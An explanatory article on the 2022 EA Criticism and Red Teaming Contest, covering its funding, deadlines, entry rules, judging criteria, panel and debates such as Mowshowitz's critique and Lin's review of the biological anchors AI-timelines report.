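# The 2022 EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest: rules, prizes and judging

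## Who ran the contest and who could enter

The EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest was a 2022 writing competition that awarded prizes for criticism of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with given resources. Its members might give to charities that prevent malaria, or take jobs working on pandemics or the treatment of farmed animals. They do much of their arguing on the EA Forum, a public discussion site, and most of the contest's 341 entries appeared there as ordinary posts.

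Red teaming means setting out the strongest reasonable case against a plan or claim, whether or not one believes it. According to *Red teaming*, an entry in the Forum's wiki, the term appears to come from United States military exercises in which a "red team" played the enemy and attacked a "blue team" to expose its weak points. In EA, it has come to mean looking for errors in the movement's popular or prestigious views.

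### The organisers and the money

Three people ran the contest and posted about it under their Forum usernames. *Announcing a contest* (Lizka, finm and jtm, 2022) lists them as Lizka Vaintrob, Content Specialist at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA); Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford; and Joshua Teperowski Monrad, a biosecurity program associate at Effective Giving, which advises donors.

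The prize money came from the regranting programme of the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at the crypto exchange FTX. The programme gave chosen individuals a budget to hand out as grants. CEA supplied operational support, such as coordination between the judges. Lizka Vaintrob and colleagues wrote that the EA Forum was "not sponsoring this prize, and isn't liable for it", though the Forum was less separate from the contest than this suggests, since CEA runs it and Vaintrob worked on it.

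FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, about six weeks after the results came out. One reader asked under the launch post whether the revelations about Bankman-Fried changed anything about the contest, and got no answer there. Noah Birnbaum (2024) asked in *Prizes for EA red teaming* whether such prizes would ever return. Birnbaum, a Forum user and not one of the organisers, understood that they had stopped because of the FTX funding.

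### Why pay for criticism

The organisers ran the contest mainly because they thought good criticism was in short supply relative to its value. Someone who spends a week checking another person's sources may help everybody who relies on them, but gets little recognition. Work with narrow conclusions also draws less attention than a sweeping attack, even when it is more useful. Lizka and finm (2022) added in *Resource for criticisms and red teaming*, a guide for entrants, that many people feel tense and stressed about writing any criticism.

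Lizka and colleagues thought the lack of feedback mattered more for nonprofits than for firms. A company that sells something nobody wants learns fairly quickly from its losses that something is wrong, but a charity can keep raising money while achieving very little, because its fundraising need not depend on its results. Charity evaluators such as GiveWell supply some of the missing feedback, and Lizka and colleagues wanted comparable rigour for EA's own organisations, including those whose output is hard to measure. They worried most about longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, because its ideas are new and little tested. Lizka and finm also argued that longtermist projects may have fewer obvious feedback loops, so outsiders might catch mistakes that staff can't see.

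The remaining reasons were about the movement's culture. EA was growing, and the organisers feared that newcomers would defer too much. They cited a talk by the philosopher William MacAskill at that year's EA Global, the movement's conference, about social movements that become clubs with compulsory beliefs, especially once funding depends on holding them. They also suspected pluralistic ignorance, in which people in EA privately doubt a claim but assume that everyone else, including experts, is confident in it. Finally, they thought a prize might bring in outside views, since people in the network mostly hear from one another.

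In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2022) was glad that somebody was paying for public criticism but thought this rationale treated two projects as one. Mowshowitz argued that buying a batch of careful fact-checks is worthwhile but a much more modest goal than asking for criticism that changes minds about important things. Mowshowitz also thought that professing the right beliefs already helped quite a lot in getting EA money.

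The first point seems right, and it limits the supply argument. Cash makes sense for the fact-checker, who lacks only a reward. It does less for a critic who worries about a future grant or job, since most of the prizes were $1,000 and offending a funder could cost many times that.

### The timetable, and a deadline that moved

Lizka, finm and jtm (2022) first announced the contest in March, in *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming*. They committed to supporting critical work and asked Forum users for advice while the details were still open. The organisers published the full rules in June, which gave entrants three months.

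| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Pre-announcement |
| 1 June | Launch, with full rules |
| 26–29 August | Vaintrob moves the deadline |
| 1 September, 22:59 UTC | Deadline in the launch post (11:59 pm British Summer Time) |
| 2 September, 11:59 UTC | Deadline after the move (11:59 pm on 1 September, "Anywhere on Earth") |
| 7 September | Vaintrob warns of a possible delay to the results |
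| 1 October, 01:50 UTC | Results |

Entrants gained thirteen hours because of a mistake about the deadline's time zone. On 25 August a reader asked which time zone applied. Vaintrob replied the next day that the organisers had never specified one, and so chose the most generous option, "Anywhere on Earth", which is twelve hours behind UTC. Another reader then pointed out that the launch post had specified 11:59 pm British Summer Time, which is one hour ahead of UTC. Vaintrob apologised for having missed this while skimming, and on 29 August committed to the later deadline.

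A piece posted at 10:00 UTC on 2 September would have been on time, because Vaintrob's commitment to use Anywhere on Earth time replaced the launch post's rule. In that time zone it was still 10 pm on 1 September, almost two hours before the deadline. Under the launch post's rule, the piece would have been eleven hours late, because it was already 11 am on 2 September in Britain.

The Forum page *Criticism and Red Teaming Contest*, which lists posts carrying the contest's tag, shows at least fifteen that went up between the two deadlines, one of them three minutes before the later one. Another, *An Evaluation of Animal Charity Evaluators*, appeared at 04:33 UTC on 2 September and later won $5,000. It would have missed the original deadline by more than five hours, unless its anonymous author had also submitted it privately beforehand.

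The change was a little unfair to anyone who read only the launch post, which still gave the British time, and gave up at midnight. But Vaintrob announced it several days ahead, and said the organisers would not accept late entries or mark down last-minute ones.

The organisers had promised results by the end of September. On 7 September Vaintrob warned that the announcement might slip by a week or two because they had received more entries than expected and several judges were short of time. According to the tag page, the results came out at 01:50 UTC on 1 October 2022, when it was still the evening of 30 September in New York.

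### Ways to enter

Entrants did not need a formal or significant affiliation with EA, and the organisers hoped that outside subject experts would take part. Entrants could post on the Forum with the contest's tag or fill in a form. Of the 341 submissions, 105 came through the form. The form was for writing published elsewhere, though Lizka and colleagues encouraged those authors to copy their work to the Forum too, if copyright allowed.

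People could enter anonymously through a nameless Forum account or through the form. Two of the seven $5,000 prizes went to anonymous accounts, "eaanonymous1234" and "AnonymousEAForumAccount". A reader with the username QixiSail said that people who have spent years inside EA may have the most valuable criticism, but that colleagues will recognise them if they draw on that experience. QixiSail asked what would protect them from backlash. Moorhouse answered that the best plan would depend on the circumstances, and offered to involve CEA's community health team or to pass a criticism on privately. The offer was reasonable, but not much use to someone whose complaint was about CEA.

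Entrants could also keep their entries private. A few stayed entirely private, and one of these won an honourable mention, the lowest prize tier. Its author, Nuño Sempere, had already published evaluations of several EA organisations and shared this one directly with the organisation it concerned.

The rules allowed entries that already had funding, and the organisers would consider funding a large project in advance. People could also refer someone else's writing, and the first person to refer a winner who had not entered would receive a small bounty. A $5,000 prize went to *Notes on effective altruism*, which Michael Nielsen published on a personal website and a Forum user linked to two days after the launch.

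Readers settled much of the rest by asking questions under the launch post:

- Co-authors could enter together. Vaintrob said that the team would receive the prize and could divide it as they liked, and advised anyone who wanted an unequal split to agree on it beforehand.
- One person could enter several pieces. Gavin Leech, one of the judges, saw no objection "as long as it's not salami sliced". One user, RedTeamPseudonym, tagged six posts in three days, on subjects from hiring to library copies of e-books.
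- An author could post a rough version, collect comments and enter a better one later. Vaintrob said that tagging the early version would not count against the final one.
- A series of posts could count as one entry. Moorhouse suggested that its author submit the whole series and point out the most critical parts.

Very short entries counted as well. Moorhouse preferred an unpolished criticism to no criticism, and the blogger behind Applied Divinity Studies, another judge, was willing to give a prize to a good enough Twitter thread. Somebody tagged a TikTok video. A reader who asked whether 7,000 to 10,000 words would be a problem got no reply in the thread, but length can't have been disqualifying, because one of the $5,000 winners, a critique of CEA's community building, has an estimated reading time of 66 minutes.

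All this made the contest easy to enter, but it didn't give everyone an equal chance. A commenter called quinn pointed out that well-connected writers can circulate a draft before publishing and get detailed comments, which reliably improve an essay. If the best essays simply win, some of the prize money rewards knowing the right people. The rule on revised entries helped somewhat. The reader who had asked about it did so on behalf of friends outside EA, who could now post a first attempt and get their comments in public. But strangers would still have to read that first attempt, and another newcomer complained in the same thread that a new post seemed to be invisible on the Forum.

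### The March cutoff

Entries had to be recent, but they did not have to be written for the contest. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* appeared on 19 May, almost two weeks before the launch, and won $5,000. The organisers did not want people to hold back finished work until the contest opened, so they told them in the pre-announcement to go ahead and post it.

The two announcements disagree about the exact starting date. In March, Lizka and colleagues said that if the contest went ahead they would accept pieces posted from that week onwards, and specified the week beginning 21 March. In June, Lizka and colleagues said that they were accepting posts from the date of the pre-announcement, 25 March. A piece posted on 22 March therefore qualified under the first statement and failed under the second. (Leech muddied things further by telling a reader that entries had to be written "after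 March 2022", which taken literally excludes both dates.)

The June date applies because it is in the final rules, and the March post warned that details could change. An author who had relied on the earlier promise would still have had a fair complaint, particularly since the June post does not mention a change. The discrepancy looks more like a mistake than a decision. It may not have affected anyone, since the tag page lists no posts from 21 to 24 March, although an entry sent through the form might not appear there.

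The organisers disqualified about 45 submissions, roughly 13 per cent of the total, usually because they predated the cutoff.

One critic objected that excellent older criticism deserved a reward too, and that criticism written to the judges' timetable was more likely to share EA's basic assumptions and adjust the details. Leech's comments under the launch post support the first point. Leech recalled a debate, about ten years too old to enter, between left-wing Oxford students and the early staff of 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation. Leech thought the students had the weaker case overall, but that one of them, Mills, made two points that describe the biggest changes in EA practice over the following decade. One was about systemic change, and the other was about the streetlight fallacy, the habit of looking only where looking is easy.

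The argument for a cutoff is that awarding prizes to old essays doesn't produce new criticism. But the organisers also wanted good examples for later critics to copy, and a ten-year-old argument that turned out to be right is a better example than a new one whose worth nobody can know yet. Leech offered a separate form for older pieces and apologised that it had no prize money yet.

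## What the organisers asked for: topics, formats and criteria

The organisers set no topics. Lizka and colleagues explained that any list would leave things out, and sent entrants instead to a post in which Joshua Monrad had sorted critiques of EA into four categories:

- normative questions, about what is valuable and what people ought to do
- empirical questions, such as how likely human extinction is this century, along with theories of how change comes about
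- institutions and organisations, for instance how open a funder is or what a charity achieved last year
- social norms and practices, including how people in EA treat each other as friends, partners and housemates

Monrad had noticed that people who argue about "criticism of EA" often have different kinds of criticism in mind and talk past each other. Monrad also warned that criticism can be worse than no criticism if it makes a movement look open while nobody acts on it.

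### Where the suggested topics came from

In the companion guide, Lizka and finm did link to a list of topics, compiled by Training for Good. That organisation ran its own Red Team Challenge, which taught people red teaming and then put them in small teams to criticise a particular claim. The list is almost certainly Training for Good's *Red Teaming Topics*, written for those teams, who had to choose a topic by 9 May. That document gives the contact address of Cillian Crosson, whom Lizka and finm thanked for feedback and resources.

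For most items, the team would test the arguments for a published claim. Under AI safety, teams could examine why Open Philanthropy, one of EA's largest funders, treats advanced AI as a major priority. They could also examine an essay on how AI governance work might do good, or a post by Holden Karnofsky on AI timelines (forecasts of when very powerful AI will arrive). The remaining AI items are three reports commissioned by Open Philanthropy. One estimates how much computing power would match a human brain, another forecasts AI's arrival by comparison with biology (the "biological anchors" report), and the third forecasts it from much more general evidence.

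The longtermism items are more varied and include any chapter of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and the case for "patient philanthropy", which means investing money now to give more later. Teams could ask whether philanthropists should buy coal mines, or whether a given biosecurity project could cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by about 1 per cent. They could also pick any project idea published by the FTX Future Fund, which funded the contest.

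Cause prioritisation, or comparing problems to decide which should get money and effort first, has no heading of its own. Two of the broadest questions about it are under philosophical foundations: whether people should maximise the expected value of their actions, and whether reducing extinction risk has positive expected value at all. Under global health, a team could compare economic growth with the kinds of aid tested in randomised trials, or snakebite treatment with GiveWell's recommended charities. Other headings cover the welfare of invertebrates and the governance of outer space. Teams could also dispute that a criticism contest on the EA Forum was a good idea.

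The organisers didn't give entrants a list of the best existing criticism. Tyler Alterman, who later won a prize, had asked for one in the comments on the pre-announcement, expecting that people would otherwise repeat old points. The guide linked to only some earlier critiques, and Alterman's prediction was fairly accurate. In *What I learned from the criticism contest*, a judge who read 170 entries reported dozens of new points but also that most people made the same ones, some of which critics had been making since 2011.

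*Critiques of EA that I want to read*, an entry by Abraham Rowe, suggested more topics. Rowe had no time to write all the critiques that seemed worth having, so Rowe listed them and hoped others would write them. The list won a prize, although the judges complained that it did not say which critiques mattered most.

### Seven suggested formats

The organisers were more willing to suggest kinds of writing. Entrants could choose from seven formats or ignore them all:

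- A *minimal-trust investigation* means suspending trust in other people's judgement and checking a claim for oneself, ideally until one can keep up with the experts on it. Lizka and finm warned that this is extremely hard work.
- *Red teaming* was open to writers who did not believe their own case, as long as they told the reader so.
- *Fact-checking* means tracing an important claim back to its source. Some claims in EA start as tentative examples and become accepted facts through repetition.
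- In an *adversarial collaboration*, two people with opposing views work out exactly where they disagree. They might end up with a forecast on which they would bet differently, or an experiment that would settle the matter.
- *Clarifying a confusion* suits somebody who can't see why most people in EA believe something but isn't confident that they are wrong.
- *Evaluating an organisation* means examining its plans, main claims and track record. Lizka and finm encouraged evaluators to contact the organisation before publishing, since it might hold private information that answers a criticism.
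- *Steelmanning* means putting somebody else's argument in its strongest form, here by explaining outside criticism to readers in EA.

### The judges' question and the seven criteria

Overall, Lizka and colleagues wanted to reward a piece according to how much it changed a judge's mind about something important. This included both switching to a new best guess and becoming significantly more or less confident. The organisers also listed seven virtues that the judges would look for.

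| Criterion | What it asked of a writer | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Question some part of EA theory or practice | The writer may conclude that it was broadly right |
| Important | Choose an issue that affects how much good the movement can do | None stated |
| Constructive and action-relevant | Recommend a specific, realistic action or change of belief | "Where possible"; just pointing out a fault is fine |
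| Transparent and legible | State one's expertise, confidence and data, and what would change one's mind; make the argument easy to dispute | None stated |
| Aware | Look for existing replies and deal with them | None stated |
| Novel | Offer a new argument, or a familiar one in a new way | "Not always necessary" |
| Focused | Stick to a few arguments about a few specific things | Often best, "but not always" |

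All seven criteria were technically optional. Lizka and colleagues did not expect every winner to do well on all of them, and said that some formats made this impossible. They gave no weights, though the companion guide describes transparency as one of the most important criteria. They also asked for clear writing and discouraged personal attacks and speculation about people's motives. They did not favour caution over ambition, and were just as interested to hear that EA was not weird enough.

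The March draft had only four criteria: critical, important, novel and constructive. A reader, rosehadshar, worried that the demand for novelty would put people off useful but unoriginal work, such as rechecking old claims, or make them exaggerate how original they were. The organisers allowed for this concern in the June wording.

### Why an entry could end by agreeing with its target

A more important change also came from readers. Two days after the pre-announcement, a user called Ardenlk asked whether writers had to end up disagreeing with whatever they examined. Ardenlk imagined somebody who starts a post because they doubt that EA should care so much about neglectedness, meaning how few resources a problem already gets, but decides while writing that it matters after all. A contest that paid only for criticism would push this person to conclude the opposite.

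Ryan Carey had the same worry, and also thought that unbiased questioning tends to be more useful than commissioned scepticism. Another reader, JackM, pointed out that the contest already welcomed minimal-trust investigations, which could support or undermine the claims they examined.

Fin Moorhouse agreed with all three that day. Moorhouse had used "critical" to mean starting with a critical mindset, and thought the contest should be "incentivising the process, not the conclusion". Ardenlk was satisfied as long as the final announcement made this explicit, which it did. Lizka and colleagues said they would happily give a prize to someone who checked a text's arguments and sources, found they held up, and published the notes.

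The rule removed a penalty for agreeing, but it could not make agreement as rewarding as disagreement. A judge who is already 95 per cent sure of a claim can't become much surer, so a careful confirmation would score poorly on whether it changed minds. Moorhouse had noted in the same exchange that convincing negative conclusions about key claims are usually more informative. A confirmation would do best if it supported a claim that judges relied on but privately doubted.

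### A worked example: Lin's review of the biological anchors report

Jennifer Lin won one of the top prizes for a review of the biological anchors report, which is also on Training for Good's list. In the report, Ajeya Cotra tried to forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used six comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation the training would take, then estimated when that much would become affordable.

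The largest comparison, the evolution anchor, counts all the computation that animals' brains have ever done. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) set out the calculation in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. Neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds. About 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, and the average animal's brain performed about 10⁴ operations a second, roughly as many as a nematode worm's.

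10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ operations

Evolution produced human intelligence with that much computation. Engineers should need no more if their methods are at least as efficient as natural selection, so Cotra treated the figure as a rough upper limit.

Lin doubted that it was one. To rerun evolution on computers, engineers would first have to define a range of possible brain designs to search, and Lin argued that nobody knows how to do this, because brains have complicated feedback loops and their structure changes during an animal's life. The range may be too narrow to include any design that works, or too wide for the search to find one. Engineers would also need to simulate an environment and connect the simulated brains to it. Lin thought this was technically feasible but might take up a significant share of the total computation, and Cotra's calculation leaves it out.

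Lin also questioned whether existing kinds of AI would become transformative just by getting bigger, since the brain might depend on some "special sauce" that they lack. When Lin later shared the review on the discussion site LessWrong, as *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, a commenter thought the dispute was a matter of intuition. On the commenter's reading, Lin gave about a 50 per cent chance that the brain has a special ingredient that engineers would fail to find, Cotra gave about 10 per cent, and the commenter thought even 5 per cent was generous. Lin accepted this description and replied that the main point was that this one unknown might matter more than the rest of the calculation, so people should try harder to estimate it.

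The judges' comments on Lin's review follow the criteria closely. They thought Cotra's report was an important target because many longtermist plans depend on AI timelines and the report had become a standard reference. They found the review clear despite its difficult subject, and liked how openly Lin admitted uncertainty or confusion. They also thought it made central criticisms and useful suggestions for research. Lin had explained why readers might not accept Cotra's conclusions, but the judges complained that the review gave little help to people who had to make decisions before anyone had better arguments.

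Later events have counted against Lin's doubts about existing AI. Scott Alexander wrote in 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that no new paradigm had been needed so far and that progress had come from more computation. Cotra's central forecast, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. Alexander attributed most of the error to algorithms, which Cotra expected to improve by about 30 per cent a year but which improved by about 200 per cent. This does not make the prize a mistake, because the judges were asked to reward changes of mind and could not check them against later events.

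### Mowshowitz's objection

Zvi Mowshowitz thought the criteria would discourage the criticism that EA most needed. The objection began in a short Twitter exchange, preserved in *Transcript of a Twitter Discussion on EA from June 2022* (2022). People there asked what exactly was wrong with the announcement, and Mowshowitz answered with a line-by-line reading in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*.

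Mowshowitz loved the question about changed minds and wanted the judges to use nothing else. Most of the seven virtues help to change minds, so a judge who asks whether a mind has changed has already counted them. Scoring them again rewards writers for looking like good critics. Mowshowitz described two teachers who set an essay on population ethics, and thought the announcement sounded like the first. The first teacher specifies the font, margins and length and takes off marks for mistakes. The second asks students to justify a position and mentions that it will probably take four or five pages.

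The demand for constructive proposals bothered Mowshowitz most. Telling people not to report a problem until they have a solution is a common way to suppress criticism, and a red team's job is to find where a plan will fail, not to fix it. A critic who thinks EA should stop doing something may have no replacement to offer. Mowshowitz would have deleted this criterion, or asked writers to state which beliefs should change and, if they could, what EA should do as a result, including anything it should stop doing.

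Mowshowitz had complaints about most of the others:

- Most of the text under "critical" reassures writers that they need not disagree. Mowshowitz would have required every piece to show some way in which minds should change, and accepted that a pure confirmation would lose out.
- "Important" covers only what matters for doing good "as a movement", although good done outside EA is worth just as much.
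- Asking about expertise may scare off people without credentials, and some true points are hard to make legible.
- "Aware" rewards answering objections that somebody has already published, when writers should look for any good reason that they might be wrong.

The formats seemed just as limiting. Mowshowitz thought that most of them suited checking specific points, and that people in EA who steelman an outsider's argument are tempted to rewrite it in their own terms and lose the best part. No format was meant for critics with a basic disagreement of their own. Mowshowitz listed 21 assumptions that seemed to underlie the contest, including utilitarianism, the emphasis on measurement and the value of recruiting more people to EA. The panel consisted entirely of insiders, which added to the problem.

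Much of Mowshowitz's criticism goes beyond what the organisers wrote. They said it was fine just to point out a fault, welcomed broad criticism, and offered an extra prize for work that might significantly change EA's course. Mowshowitz admitted that a literal reading did not support every charge, but replied that people respond to the overall impression. That is hard to test because nobody can count the essays that critics were discouraged from writing. One reader complained that Mowshowitz had rejected a list of principles without explaining why, which made it hard for even a sympathetic reader to change their mind. Mowshowitz answered that explaining every disagreement would have made the post impossible to finish.

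The organisers had the better argument about the "critical" criterion. Mowshowitz's version would bring back the problem Ardenlk described, because a writer who spent weeks checking a claim would lose the prize by admitting it was true. Mowshowitz saw this danger but thought anyone who wanted to pay for checking should commission it directly.

### Is specific criticism better?

Scott Alexander had already argued almost the reverse of Mowshowitz's position in the essay *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism*, parts of which Zabel (2022), in *[Linkpost] Criticism of Criticism of Criticism, ACX* reposted on the EA Forum. Alexander compared a specific criticism of Open Philanthropy's spending on criminal justice reform with a sweeping one about social structures and individualism. Alexander could not have guessed beforehand whether the specific piece would find the programme better or worse than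 others. The sweeping piece's conclusion was easy to guess, because it amounted to saying that people are more interconnected than they think, and nobody ever says the opposite. Alexander could also name people who would gain or lose status from the specific criticism, and expected them to push back.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism*, Alexander explained that he wrote the essay expecting somebody to argue that organisations accept specific criticism to fend off criticism of their whole paradigm. Mowshowitz published something "kind of like that" only later, so the essay was not a reply to him, despite its title.

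Alexander's test fits the contest well, since a conclusion everyone can predict is unlikely to change a judge's mind. But a predictable criticism can still be true, and it may be predictable because people have ignored it for years. A criticism can also be both specific and fundamental, like Lukas Gloor's detailed alternative to the usual framework of population ethics (the study of choices about who will exist), which won a top prize. So Alexander's argument supports asking for focus but does little to defend asking for solutions.

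Entries could do well without offering a solution. Michael Nielsen won a prize for a broad critique of EA that proposed no alternative, and Gloor and Lin won top prizes with little practical advice. But the judges listed the missing alternative or advice as a weakness in all three cases, which they would have had less reason to do if they had asked only whether their minds had changed. One panellist also suspected that the more an entry challenged EA's foundations, the less likely it was to make clear recommendations, because each task takes a lot of work. If so, the constructive criterion disadvantaged fundamental critics the most, as Mowshowitz had feared.

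## Who judged the entries and how they were scored

The original panel had thirteen judges, including the three organisers. Nine of them worked for, or sat on the board of, CEA, the Future of Humanity Institute or an organisation that gives or directs EA money.

| Main connection | Judges that Lizka and colleagues listed at the launch |
|---|---|
| Centre for Effective Altruism | Lizka Vaintrob, Jessica McCurdy and Nicole Ross (staff); Owen Cotton-Barratt (board member) |
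| Future of Humanity Institute | Fin Moorhouse; TJ |
| Funders and advisers to donors | Zachary Robinson (Open Philanthropy); Charlotte Siegmann (Longview Philanthropy); Joshua Monrad (Effective Giving) |
| Elsewhere | Rebecca Kagan (law student at Harvard); Gavin Leech (founder of Arb Research); Tan Zhi Xuan (AI doctoral student at MIT); Applied Divinity Studies (blogger) |

The last group also had ties to the movement. Xuan, for example, sat on the board of EA Singapore. Ross later stepped down because of other commitments, and the organisers invited Aaron Gertler and Bruce Tsai to help with the unexpected number of entries. These changes brought the panel to fourteen.

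### The procedure

At least two judges read every entry, and no judge could veto a winner. Lizka and colleagues promised to consult outside experts on technical work that nobody on the panel could assess. They asked one to review Alex Bates's reconstruction of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model, which later won a top prize. The judges tried to talk through their disagreements, but some remained unresolved when the results came out.

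Judges had to step aside from an entry if they or the organisers felt a conflict of interest would stop them from assessing it fairly. Entrants could also ask the organisers to exclude particular judges. Xuan didn't vote on an essay about climate change because a friend had written it. For several of the winning critiques of organisations, a judge had inside knowledge that changed how they saw the criticism, and stepped aside.

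Recusal seems to have worked reasonably well, since a long critique of CEA won $5,000 from a panel that included several CEA people. But it often removes the judge who knows whether the criticism is accurate, and the organisers warned that outsiders can easily miss the point when they write about an organisation.

The scoring was not blind, because the judges could see the usernames on Forum posts. Pseudonyms hid some entrants' identities, and the organisers learned only after scoring had finished that "Froolow" was Bates and "Hazelfire" was Sam Nolan, who won an honourable mention.

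About 60 entries became finalists. The organisers did not publish the full list because they had not vetted the entries enough to feel comfortable promoting them. Vaintrob instead encouraged the judges to recommend their favourites in the comments, and several did.

### What two votes can tell you

The judges cast nearly 800 votes on 341 submissions, or about 2.3 per submission. Every submission got at least two votes, which accounts for 682 and leaves fewer than 120 extra votes. The winners of top and second prizes got at least four each. Even if all the extra votes went to finalists, the finalists averaged only about four each.

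The judges also did unequal amounts of work. Leech read 170 entries, half of the total. Leech and Tsai together gave more than a quarter of the scores, and the other twelve judges averaged fewer than 50 each.

Two votes are not much evidence about an essay. Suppose that any two judges' scores have a correlation of 0.3, which is a made-up figure, since the organisers published no scores. A standard formula then predicts how closely the average from *n* judges would match the average from another *n* judges:

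correlation = 0.3*n* / (1 + 0.3(*n* − 1))

This is 0.46 for two judges and 0.63 for four. So a different pair of judges could easily have chosen a different set of $1,000 winners, while the higher prizes depended somewhat less on chance. The organisers more or less admitted this, warning that some honourable mentions had only two scores and that readers should not take the prize as a strong endorsement.

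If extra votes went mainly to promising entries, as the higher minimum for the larger prizes suggests, they were more useful for correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. A good essay that drew two unsympathetic judges would probably never have got a third.

Losing entrants had little way to check how their entries were judged, since the organisers did not plan to contact them. One had attached a note about two typos on an EA website. Only one was fixed, and the entrant worried that nobody had read their entry. Someone replied, offering to look into it privately.

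### Strong advocates over consensus

The organisers were willing to give a prize to an entry that some judges strongly supported and others disliked, because rewarding only essays that satisfied everyone would favour uncontroversial ones. They particularly had in mind challenges to EA's basic framework. It is often unclear whether such a challenge helps, but one that does can matter a great deal.

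The organisers did not say how they combined the judges' scores into a ranking, which matters when judges disagree about an essay. Suppose four judges score two essays out of ten, giving the first 6, 6, 6 and 6 and the second 10, 9, 2 and 2. The first has the higher average, and a veto would eliminate the second. But the second is far more valuable if the two judges who scored it highly are right.

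This seems like the right policy for a contest about changing minds, but it works badly with so few readers, because an essay first has to reach a judge who would advocate for it. If one judge in five would love a particular critique, the chance that at least one of them reads it is 36 per cent with two randomly chosen judges and 59 per cent with four.

A judge's support did not always win an entry a prize. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, a critique of how EA recruits people, finished just below the prize threshold. Leech, one of the judges, thought it "was robbed", and another judge recommended it.

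### Were the judges too close to EA?

Two days after the launch, a commenter called One-time pad asked what percentage of the panel were longtermists, saying that almost all of them seemed to be or worked in fields that strongly implied it. One-time pad also asked how an outsider was supposed to trust such a panel, and predicted that the contest would pay people for "parroting back the status quo".

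Leech sympathised, and thought EA should take conflicts of interest more seriously in general. But Leech considered this subtly the wrong question, and cared instead about how rational the judges are, meaning how often they change their minds in response to different arguments from different kinds of people. Leech also mentioned having spent time in international development and having been a socialist, and claimed to be more worried about existential risk than committed to longtermism. Applied Divinity Studies replied that people should also ask how many judges were "neartermists", who give priority to people and animals alive now, and mentioned donating to neartermist causes.

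Leech's question is the better one, but someone who doesn't know the judges can't answer it. A person deciding whether to spend a month on an essay can look up where the judges work, but has no record of how often they change their minds. The replies came from two of the four judges with the weakest institutional ties, so they are weak evidence about the nine with stronger ties.

QixiSail raised a related worry, that EA's most serious blind spots would be in its own ways of thinking and arguing, and asked whether the organisers had considered judges from outside EA. Moorhouse replied that having insiders as judges showed that EA's major institutions were invested in the contest, and that people who know a subject well are best placed to notice which criticisms of it are underrated. Moorhouse also doubted that every judge would strongly identify as an effective altruist, and said that if an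 entry's style was unfamiliar but its argument looked promising, the judges would try to understand it, for instance by calling the author.

Applied Divinity Studies added that an essay people in EA could not understand was unlikely to improve EA. Mowshowitz disliked the all-insider panel but accepted part of this argument. He agreed that if the aim is to change insiders' minds, an outsider can hardly judge whether that has happened.

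Moorhouse's second reason is convincing for a critique of GiveWell's spreadsheets, but much less so for a critique of something all the judges take for granted, because their familiarity with EA is then the problem. Michael Nielsen suggested a second panel of people strongly opposed to EA, perhaps united by some other ideology, and expected that they might reach different conclusions. Comparing the two sets of winners would have given the organisers some idea of how much the insiders' assumptions mattered.

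### What the judges thought afterwards

Leech thought the contest was great overall but complained that almost all the academic papers addressed EA as it had been years earlier, before its turn towards longtermism. Some just criticised a 2009 work by the philosopher Peter Singer. Leech also complained that other entrants spent a lot of time on what to call things, or wanted to split the movement into neartermist and longtermist halves. Many suggestions would have made EA more like everything else. Leech saw some merit in these but thought adopting them all would destroy the movement.

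This last complaint gives some support to One-time pad. An outsider who thinks EA has strange priorities will naturally recommend more ordinary ones, and Leech, the judge who read the most entries, saw such recommendations as a recurring fault. But Leech also endorsed a criticism outsiders often make, that EA doesn't act as though it knows how uncertain cause prioritisation is.

Leech's explanation for the lack of fundamental critiques among the winners was that they take years to work. A reader is not persuaded at the time, but notices the problem a little more whenever it comes up, and after about three years has become a different person and forgotten the essay. If so, a month after the deadline was far too early to ask whether an entry had changed a judge's mind. (Leech blamed the weakness of the judges as well, but thought it mattered less.)

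Entries that changed minds quickly did not always win large prizes. Étienne Fortier-Dubois's essay on aesthetics and Elizabeth Van Nostrand's on vegan nutrition each won $1,000, though Leech listed them as the two that had most changed Leech's own mind. Leech had been vegan for ten years, and Van Nostrand's essay persuaded Leech that EA had got its message about diet wrong and had plausibly done some harm.

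Xuan, who read far fewer entries, described themself as left-leaning and non-consequentialist, both minority positions in EA. Non-consequentialists do not judge actions by their results alone. Xuan at first doubted that the contest would attract thoughtful critiques of EA's foundations, but was pleasantly surprised. Xuan strongly agreed with Lukas Gloor's essay and thought that people who took it seriously would change their views about what it means to do good.

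Xuan still thought that important kinds of critique were missing, especially well-informed socialist or anarchist ones written in terms that people in EA could appreciate. The loudest online critics had stayed away, which did not surprise Xuan, since people who want EA to disappear have no reason to improve it. Xuan would probably have framed the contest differently to attract more of the missing critiques.

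Xuan also thought that an entry on demographics and power in EA, which won nothing, deserved at least $5,000. The entry examined the charges that EA is neocolonialist and too white, Western and male. Its main example was how GiveWell sets moral weights, the numbers it uses to compare benefits such as saving a life and raising an income. Despite these objections, Xuan became more optimistic about the format.

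### Judging an attack on the contest

Mowshowitz's critique of the contest was itself an entry, so every judge had a conflict of interest. The recusal rule could not be applied in full, because no one would have been left to judge the essay. At least one judge stepped aside, and the others judged it.

The judges gave Mowshowitz's essay an honourable mention. Mowshowitz had set up a prediction market on whether it would win at least a second prize, which it did not. The judges particularly liked its list of 21 assumptions behind EA, although many of them disagreed with it. Leech put the essay among the best that Leech disagreed with, and found only two errors in the list. Xuan broadly agreed with the essay.

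The judges complained that Mowshowitz's essay was long, somewhat convoluted and short of recommendations that people in EA would find actionable. The last complaint is awkward because Mowshowitz had argued that judges should not ask for such recommendations. The judges may have been right about the essay, but they used their own criteria to settle a dispute about those criteria. The organisers had already consulted outsiders on technical entries and could have asked one or two to score this essay.

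### The essay about Bankman-Fried's money

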